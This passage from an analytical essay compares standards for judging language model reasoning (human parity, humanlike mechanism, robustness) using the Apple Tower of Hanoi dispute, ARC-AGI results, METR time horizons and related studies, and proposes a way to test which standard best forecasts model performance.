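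Claude 3.7's results fit this explanation less well. If it got 75% of the 7-disk lists right, a steady error rate would give about 56% with eight disks, but it got almost none right. This suggests that it made more mistakes per move when it had more disks to keep track of. It also sometimes made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100), though with a steady error rate the position of the first mistake shouldn't depend on the number of disks. Claude's tendency to give up on large puzzles may explain this.

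Shojaee and colleagues argue that random errors are not the cause, because R1 also failed at eight disks when they set it to always choose the most probable next token. That setting removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the most probable next move can still be wrong.

Slips can't explain why the models failed at River Crossing, because a solver that gets 99.3% of moves right would finish an 11-move list 93% of the time. The puzzle has no simple method, so the solver has to search for a solution. Chan is critical of the Apple paper, but one of his observations supports it here. Models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used its usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", than when it was about actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer after reasoning that had never reached it, so they had probably memorized the solution. New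 names don't change the problem, so this is a clear failure by the robustness standard, though Chan gives no figures.

Little seems to have been published on how newer models do on all four puzzles. Lawsen reports that Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 could write a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi with "very high accuracy", but in too few trials to give a reliable figure. Chan says that current models write such programs easily. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, mentions a report that o3-pro could sometimes solve at least one of the puzzles. A good score today would be harder to interpret, since the dispute made the puzzles famous and developers may have trained models on them.

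### Marcus's answer

Almost nobody writes out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Chan says that he would write a program instead, and that by the paper's logic he lacks generalizable reasoning too. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple team's lead authors, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that this parity argument misses the point. He said the team's claim was that the models' written reasoning isn't logical and that giving them the method didn't help, not that models are unintelligent because they have limits and people don't.

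By contrast, Marcus argues in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that we can expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He concedes that many people fail with eight disks, although he cites no data, but says we invented computers because people are unreliable at long, tedious calculations. He points out that cars have more stamina than we do and that calculators don't make arithmetical errors. He adds that people who fail often do so for lack of memory, which shouldn't limit a machine with gigabytes of it.

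The remark about memory is weaker than it looks, because a model that can reread its moves still has to work out from them where every disk is now. GPT-4 had trouble using the shuffled alphabet even though all of it was in the prompt.

Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that a model that solves six disks and fails at eight gives its users a false sense of security. They can't know in advance which size or variant it will fail on, so they have to test everything. This is a good reason to want more than human parity, and it doesn't depend on how well people do.

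Marcus also writes that if a model can't do what first-semester students program routinely, the chances that such models will reach AGI seem remote. Chan replies that the intelligence people use across many domains doesn't include writing out 1,023 moves, but does include noticing that a program would do the job better and writing one. He asks why we should judge the language model alone, when even ordinary chatbots can run code.

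Marcus accepts that models can solve some of the puzzles with code, and counts this as a victory for his view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs. Both sides agree that a model with code can often solve the Tower of Hanoi, but they disagree about what that shows about the model. Shojaee and colleagues compare such a model to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. The comparison is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, because the program is all over the internet. A better test would change a rule so that the standard program no longer works, and let the model write a new one.

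### A standard that nobody meets

The philosopher Cameron Buckner criticizes *anthropofabulation*, which means judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human abilities, such as an idealized person who never makes mistakes. Marcus doesn't do this, since he openly asks for more than people can do. Wu and colleagues come closer to it, because they use people who generalize to new situations, alongside the physicists, as examples of the ideal learner. But the experiments with syllogisms and card tasks show that people's accuracy often depends on how familiar or believable the material is.

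An ideal learner with limited time and memory may also not do equally well under every rule. If it meets base 10 a million times as often as base 9, it makes sense for it to become faster and more accurate in base 10, as people do. Chan similarly argues that any solver with limited computing power has to rely on rules of thumb that have worked before, so the useful question is how widely they apply.

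Another objection is that a standard nobody meets can't tell solvers apart. If "can reason" means never making a mistake on a problem of any length, then every person and every model fails. A ten-line program can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, given enough time, but it can't do anything else, so a test that ranks it above every person isn't measuring general reasoning.

This objection counts against using perfect robustness as a pass mark for reasoning, but you can also measure robustness by degree. You could find the number of disks at which a model's accuracy falls below 90%, or how many points it loses when the actors and agents are renamed missionaries and cannibals. You can use these figures to compare models even if none is perfect, without assuming anything about what people can do.

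### How good is good enough?

How robust a model has to be depends on what you want to claim about it.

| Claim | What the model has to do | What human scores are for |
|---|---|---|
| It can reason | Solve some problems that guessing, memory and shortcuts can't solve | Showing how often able solvers fail, and so how much a failure counts |
| It reasons as people do | Succeed and fail where people do, for the same reasons | They are the standard |
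| You can rely on it for a certain job | Fail no more often than the job allows, under the conditions of the job | Showing what you would get from a person instead |

Much of the Apple dispute comes from people answering one of these claims with evidence about another. A person's mistakes with ten disks are relevant to the first claim, and Chan uses them well there. But they don't help someone who needs a long procedure carried out exactly, which is Marcus's concern. The Apple study provides little evidence about the second claim, because it had no human participants.

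A model can be fit for a job even if it is much less accurate than a person. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, a long-standing critic of claims about reasoning models, told Marcus that the lack of a reliable underlying algorithm is "not a complete deal killer" for using them. Suppose a model suggests 20 fixes for a bug, each with an independent 5% chance of working. At least one will work 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the programmer can run the tests to find a fix that works. The model may therefore be worth using, even though no one would hire a person with a 5% success rate.

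Human parity can be far too low a bar when every step of a task has to be right. If people and a model each get 95% of steps right, the model has reached human parity, but it will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. The four-point difference on single steps more than doubles the success rate on the whole task, yet it could easily fall within a small study's margin of error.

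These figures assume that nobody corrects mistakes, but people often do. If a solver gets 95% of steps right at first and then fixes half of its mistakes, it gets 97.5% of steps right in the end and finishes 60% of 20-step tasks. If it fixes nine mistakes in ten, it finishes 90%, which is more than a solver that gets 99% of steps right and never notices its errors. A model can therefore match people's initial accuracy on every step and still finish far fewer tasks if it corrects fewer of its mistakes.

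*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a small model, Qwen3-4B, failing to detect its own mistake. It was solving a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, and its first 22 were correct. At move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It kept making invalid moves until move 63, when it stated that all the disks had arrived. Someone with a wooden set would have seen the large disk sitting on the small one. Shojaee and colleagues also found that on the hardest puzzles models often settled on an early wrong answer and used the rest of their token budget on it.

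The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. A model could instead misunderstand the instructions in 5% of tasks, get every step of those wrong, and make no other mistakes. It would also get 95% of steps right, but it would finish 95% of the 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Single-step accuracy can't distinguish this model from one whose mistakes are independent, which is one reason to measure directly how long a task a model can complete.

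Whether repetition helps also depends on whether mistakes are independent. If a model is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, running each step three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 99.3% and its success on 20 steps from 36% to 86%. But if it has misunderstood the rule, it will probably give the same wrong answer three times. When GPT-5.4 failed an ARC puzzle in one run of *PotARCin*, it usually failed it in the other run too, and voting would have helped little on those puzzles.

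## Which standard best forecasts what models can do?

Anyone deciding whether to use a model needs to forecast what it can do. A test has *predictive validity* to the extent that its scores predict results on other tasks or at a later date. A test can predict how well today's model will do on untried tasks but still be a poor guide to next year's models.

Each standard implies a forecast, though its supporters seldom state it. If human parity is the right standard, a model that matches people on one test should match them on similar tests. If humanlike mechanism matters, a model that makes the same errors as people should succeed and fail where people expect it to. If robustness matters most, accuracy on altered items should predict performance on new tasks better than accuracy on familiar items does.

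### From usual items to altered ones

For models from early 2023, accuracy on a task under its usual rules predicted accuracy under altered rules fairly well. Wu and colleagues made several tasks harder in steps and measured GPT-4's accuracy under both sets of rules. In the card game SET, each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number, and three cards form a set if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. The altered rule required exactly two of the cards to have the same number. GPT-4 had to find the last card, the last two or all three, and its accuracy under the usual rule was correlated with its accuracy under the altered one. The same correlation appeared for later notes in a melody and for different types of guitar chord. Wu and colleagues warn that it need not be causal.

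However, the correlation is little help in predicting the size of the drop. GPT-3.5, Claude v1.3 and GPT-4 were within a point of each other in base 10 but up to 38 points apart in base 9. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the base-10 scores, because all three models were near the maximum score. A few dozen base-9 sums are better evidence of whether a model can add in base 9 than any number of base-10 sums.

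The model that does better on the usual version of a task is sometimes the worse choice for an altered one. When Wu and colleagues swapped or rotated the compass directions, GPT-4 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary version and the largest drop, while PaLM-2 started lower and lost the least. This may just reflect differences in their training data. Wu and colleagues also cite a finding by McKenzie and others that larger models sometimes do worse when a task contradicts familiar text, because they rely on that text more. Forecasters should therefore be most careful with high scores on the ordinary version when the new task conflicts with common usage.

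### How people judge a model from one answer

Most people who use a model ask it a few questions and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses in a survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

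For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first didn't change people's beliefs about whether it could answer the second. If a model knows a fact about a sitcom, for example, people don't change their minds about whether it can do arithmetic. BERT, a small language model, predicted from the text of the two questions whether people would revise their beliefs, and did so much better than a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. Its predictions also suggest that people react more to failures, since the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

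People's guesses about what a model can do matter because they determine which questions it gets. Vafa and colleagues give an example, to which numbers are added here. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly sees that Model 1 is good only for arithmetic, asks it 100 sums and gets 100 right answers. The same user sees Model 2 do well on multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. Only 200 of the 300 answers are right. Model 2 is more capable, but this user gets 100 wrong answers from it and none from Model 1.

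To see whether real models cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the models' actual answers with what BERT predicted people would expect. Their score is higher when people are predicted to be confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong. Right and wrong answers count equally for a user who would trust the model at 50% confidence, but a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one for a user who needs 99% confidence.

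| Model | Trusts at 50% | Trusts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models Vafa and colleagues tested for the relaxed user and the worst for the cautious one. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The models differ by at most 0.013 in the last column, and the scores are estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could well be due to chance.

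The low scores are more striking than the ranking of the models. At the 99% setting, the score is almost entirely the average probability of error that people assigned to answers that turned out wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people would have given those answers a bit over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. For example, Llama-2 solved a problem about saving and consumer spending, which made people more confident that it could do a short sum with brackets and minus signs, but it got the sum wrong.

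These results partly support the humanlike-mechanism standard. Beger and colleagues want models that generalize as users expect, and users are worse off when their expectations are wrong. But researchers can measure whether those expectations are right without knowing anything about mechanism, as Vafa and colleagues did. Their participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model before each judgment, whereas people who use the same model every day may learn where it unexpectedly fails.

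### Hard for people, hard for models?

A weaker claim than humanlike mechanism is that models and people find the same things hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities, answering science questions and transforming text such as schedules and lists.

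The researchers gave each item a difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people they expected to fail it. They based this on simple features, such as the number of carries in a sum, and checked it against people's judgments. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and adding an 11-digit number to a 5-digit one scored 65. They also asked every question in 15 natural wordings.

For nearly every model and task, accuracy fell as the items became harder for people. This supports using human difficulty to predict which of two tasks a model is more likely to fail.

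These results don't support trusting a model on easy tasks, because the models made mistakes even on the easiest items. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% on the simplest level of any task, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect. You would confidently expect a person who solved the hard items to get the easy ones right too, but with these models you would sometimes be wrong.

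The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible but wrong answers. Someone using an old model that couldn't add soon learned not to ask it for sums. If a model can add 50-digit numbers, the same user sees no reason to double-check 3,913 + 92. These models are several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison is worth repeating on each new generation because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on easy items stays flat.

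### Predicting one item at a time

You can't predict which items a model will get right from its benchmark average alone. If a model scores 79.8% on a mathematics contest, the obvious forecast is a 79.8% chance of success on every problem, whether trivial or nearly impossible. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to improve on this forecast by describing what each item requires.

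They wrote 18 scales with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual an item is and how much work it combines. For example, an item made of ten easy additions that must all be right scores high on the last scale, even though each addition is easy. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

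A model gets a level on the same scales. An ability of 4 means that it solves about half the items at level 4, counting only items that demand no more than level 4 on the other scales. You can then compare a model's levels with what an item demands. For example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters had levels of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical school word problem from GSM8K needs 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of that benchmark right. A typical problem from the hard part of OlymMATH needs around 4, sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, so the difference in their demands also explains why one researcher can report that a model reasons well and another that it can't reason.

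For the formal forecasts, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models to estimate the probability that the model would get an item right, based on the item's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. They scored the forecasts by *AUROC*, the chance that the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does the benchmark average, since it gives every item the same probability.

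The programs' average AUROC was 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they hadn't seen and 0.75 on benchmarks they hadn't seen. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The programs' predicted probabilities differed from the true success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

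The fall to 0.75 matters most, because a user's own tasks resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar one. The earlier preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports that the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves too few failures to learn from. If they are right, the forecasts will get worse as models get stronger unless someone keeps adding harder items.

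None of the three standards describes this method well. It needs no human scores, so it can't measure parity, and it doesn't test whether a model works as people do. Its only link to people is that its scales have to make sense to them. The researchers explicitly avoided assuming that abilities correlate in models as they do in people. The method covers the main concern of the robustness standard, since one of its scales rates how unusual an item is. But Wu and colleagues' ideal learner would do just as well on unusual items, whereas this method estimates how much worse a given model does.

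The method also works only for existing models. Researchers have to run a model on the rated items before they can forecast anything about it, so they can't use its levels to forecast how its successor will do.

### Do abstract puzzles predict everyday usefulness?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that the models that did best on ARC puzzles were often not the ones people preferred as chatbots. In *On the Measure of a Model*, they compared models' scores on two versions of ARC with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Many people treat success on such puzzles as a sign of general ability, which should carry over to other tasks. Dhar and colleagues take their result as evidence that intelligence tests predict practical performance poorly.

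The evidence is weak. The comparison is a plot in a position paper, and it is hard to tell a low correlation from a moderate one by eye. Also, LMArena measures what people like, which depends on tone and length as well as correctness. A model could get much better at abstract puzzles without writing emails that people like more. ARC scores could therefore have a weak link with LMArena and still have a strong link with, say, performance on unfamiliar programming tasks. Researchers would have to check each link separately.

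Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones, and you would expect them to do very differently on a new set of tasks. They want researchers to plot success against difficulty and reward models whose success declines cleanly as tasks get harder. But their formula for generality is one divided by the spread of a model's successes over difficulty. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a smaller spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, so it gets the higher score. The curve is useful, but you also need to know the difficulty at which success drops.

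### Does a gap to people last?

Forecasts about later models that rely on human comparisons are usually pessimistic. If people find a test easy and every model fails it, the models may lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply. The ARC benchmarks are the best place to check such forecasts, because their designers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the original grid puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two people without special training solved each task. That doesn't mean the average person scores 100%, because between two and ten people tried each task, and one that only two of ten solved would still count as solved. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% fourteen months later.

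ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve all the games, and the best model scored 0.50%. The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took such scores as a sign of how far models were from humanlike adaptability. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

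The creators' description may have been fair to the models of March. But anyone who took the gap as a lasting limit would have been badly wrong within six months. The gap looked just as large on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025.

The rise is also an imperfect measure of progress, because the score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and decides what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations instead of losing them. With OpenAI's harness, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize later ran its own comparison.

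ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and compresses older parts of the conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. People playing the same games remember what happened on the previous level without special help, so the Standard harness is arguably less fair for comparing models with people. It is fairer for comparing models with each other, because the Provider Adapter harness depends on software that each company designs for its own models. Part of the gap in March may have come from differences in memory rather than in the ability to work out a new game.

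According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, presumably in the 99.9% run. ARC Prize says a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and always respond to the same move in the same way.

The optimistic forecast also did badly, since matching people on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to the next test in the same family, at least under the conditions of the time. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder described both earlier benchmarks as effectively saturated, largely because of software that developers had built around the models. Yet every leading model scored below 1% on the new games.

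These gaps also tend to shrink for reasons that have little to do with general progress. Benchmark designers keep the tasks that current models fail, so models start with scores near their worst. Once a benchmark is famous and offers prize money, developers work on it directly, as when 1,455 teams entered the ARC-AGI-2 competition in 2025. A fast rise on such a test doesn't mean that models improved equally fast on tasks developers weren't targeting.

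### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, forecasts what later models can do without comparing models' accuracy with people's. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Then it has a model try them and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model nearly always completes tasks that take a person a minute and seldom completes those that take days. Its *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

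The figure measures tasks by how long they take a person. The model may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes, and it doesn't have to work as a person does. METR's method does depend on human time putting tasks in roughly the same order of difficulty for models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give some reason to expect this, because they found that how difficult people find a task predicts models' errors. But they also found that models failed some very easy items, which suggests that a smooth curve may be too optimistic about the shortest tasks.

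The horizon depends a lot on how much reliability you want. Here is an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours, on the assumption that its odds of success double whenever the task is half as long:

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 24 minutes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2.4 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |

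The same model therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour and, if the curve holds that far, a 99% horizon of under three minutes. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, but this ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons isn't unusual. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A user who can easily check the result may care about the 50% horizon, but one who can't should look at the 80% horizon or a shorter one at a higher success rate.

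METR bases its forecast on the trend in time horizons. The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or a 17-fold increase per year. The UK's AI Security Institute later put it at about four months, or an 8-fold increase per year. Extrapolating the seven-month trend would have underestimated the speed of progress, but it would have been much more accurate than treating the ARC gaps as permanent.

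METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has few very long ones. The best models have reached the range above 16 hours, so their estimates depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Human testing is also expensive at these lengths, because each attempt at a month-long task costs a month of a skilled person's pay.

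### How to test the standards themselves

The evidence so far comes from studies with different models, tasks and measures of success, so it can't tell us which standard predicts best. A direct comparison would treat each standard as a forecaster:

1. On a fixed date, give many models and a matched group of people the same usual and altered items.
2. For each model, record its lead over people, its error consistency with them and its accuracy on the altered items.
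3. Use each measure to forecast the models' scores on tasks from other sources, and the scores of the models that will replace them. Publish the forecasts before anyone runs the tests.
4. Run the tests and compare the errors. Include a plain forecast, such as the score on the usual items, which any standard should beat.

In an invented example, people average 80% on the usual items and 70% on a new task. Under the parity forecast, a model keeps its lead over people, so one that is 10 points ahead on the usual items should get 80% on the new task. Under the robustness forecast, the model should score the same on the new task as it did on the altered items.

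The forecast from similar errors is a weighted average of people's score on the new task and the model's score on the usual items, with error consistency as the weight on people's score. Model A has a consistency of 0.2, so its forecast is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 90 = 86.

| Model | Usual items | Altered items | Error consistency | Parity forecast | Similar-errors forecast | Robustness forecast | Result on new task |
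|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.2 | 80 | 86 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 0.5 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 72 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 0.8 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 55 |

The robustness forecast is off by an average of 4.3 points, the parity forecast by 7.3 and the similar-errors forecast by 13. Repeating each model's score on the usual items would be off by 16. So in this example all three standards improve the forecast, and robustness improves it most.

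Now suppose that a year later the successor to model A gets 90% on the same task. The forecasts made from model A were 60, 80 and 86, so the robustness forecast misses by 30 points, the parity forecast by 10 and the similar-errors forecast by 4. The robustness forecast was the best for model A but is the worst for its successor. I chose the numbers to produce this reversal, but the ARC results show that it could happen. A model's failures on unfamiliar tasks can accurately predict what it will do this month, but they may also be the first thing its developers fix.

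The similar-errors rule is crude, and averages hide its main strength, which is predicting which items a model will miss. A better version would forecast each item separately, starting from the share of people who got it right, and score each forecast by its squared error. If the forecast is 0.9 and the model fails, the squared error is 0.81. A forecast of 0.5 gives 0.25 whether the model passes or fails. The similar-errors rule could then score better than other standards even if its forecast of the total score were no better.

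A real version would need far more than three models, and related models add less evidence because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 models, but from only three families. The new tasks should come from benchmarks not used in the first step, since that study's forecasts weakened on new benchmarks. The researchers would also have to fix the harness in advance. If one team tested GPT-6 Astra's successor with the Standard harness and another with the Provider Adapter, the difference in their results could easily be larger than the difference between the standards.

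None of the studies above compares the three standards in this way, but some already provide much of what the comparison needs. For today's models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues have 15 models' answers to more than 16,000 items and a fair method for holding out whole benchmarks. They would need to add people's answers and altered versions of the items, and a few hundred items would be enough to start.

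For later models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues have human difficulty estimates for items tested on several generations. A researcher could forecast GPT-4's results using only GPT-3.5's results and the human estimates, then check the forecast. A forecast that GPT-4 would fix the items people find easy before the hard ones would have failed, because GPT-4 improved mostly on the hard items.
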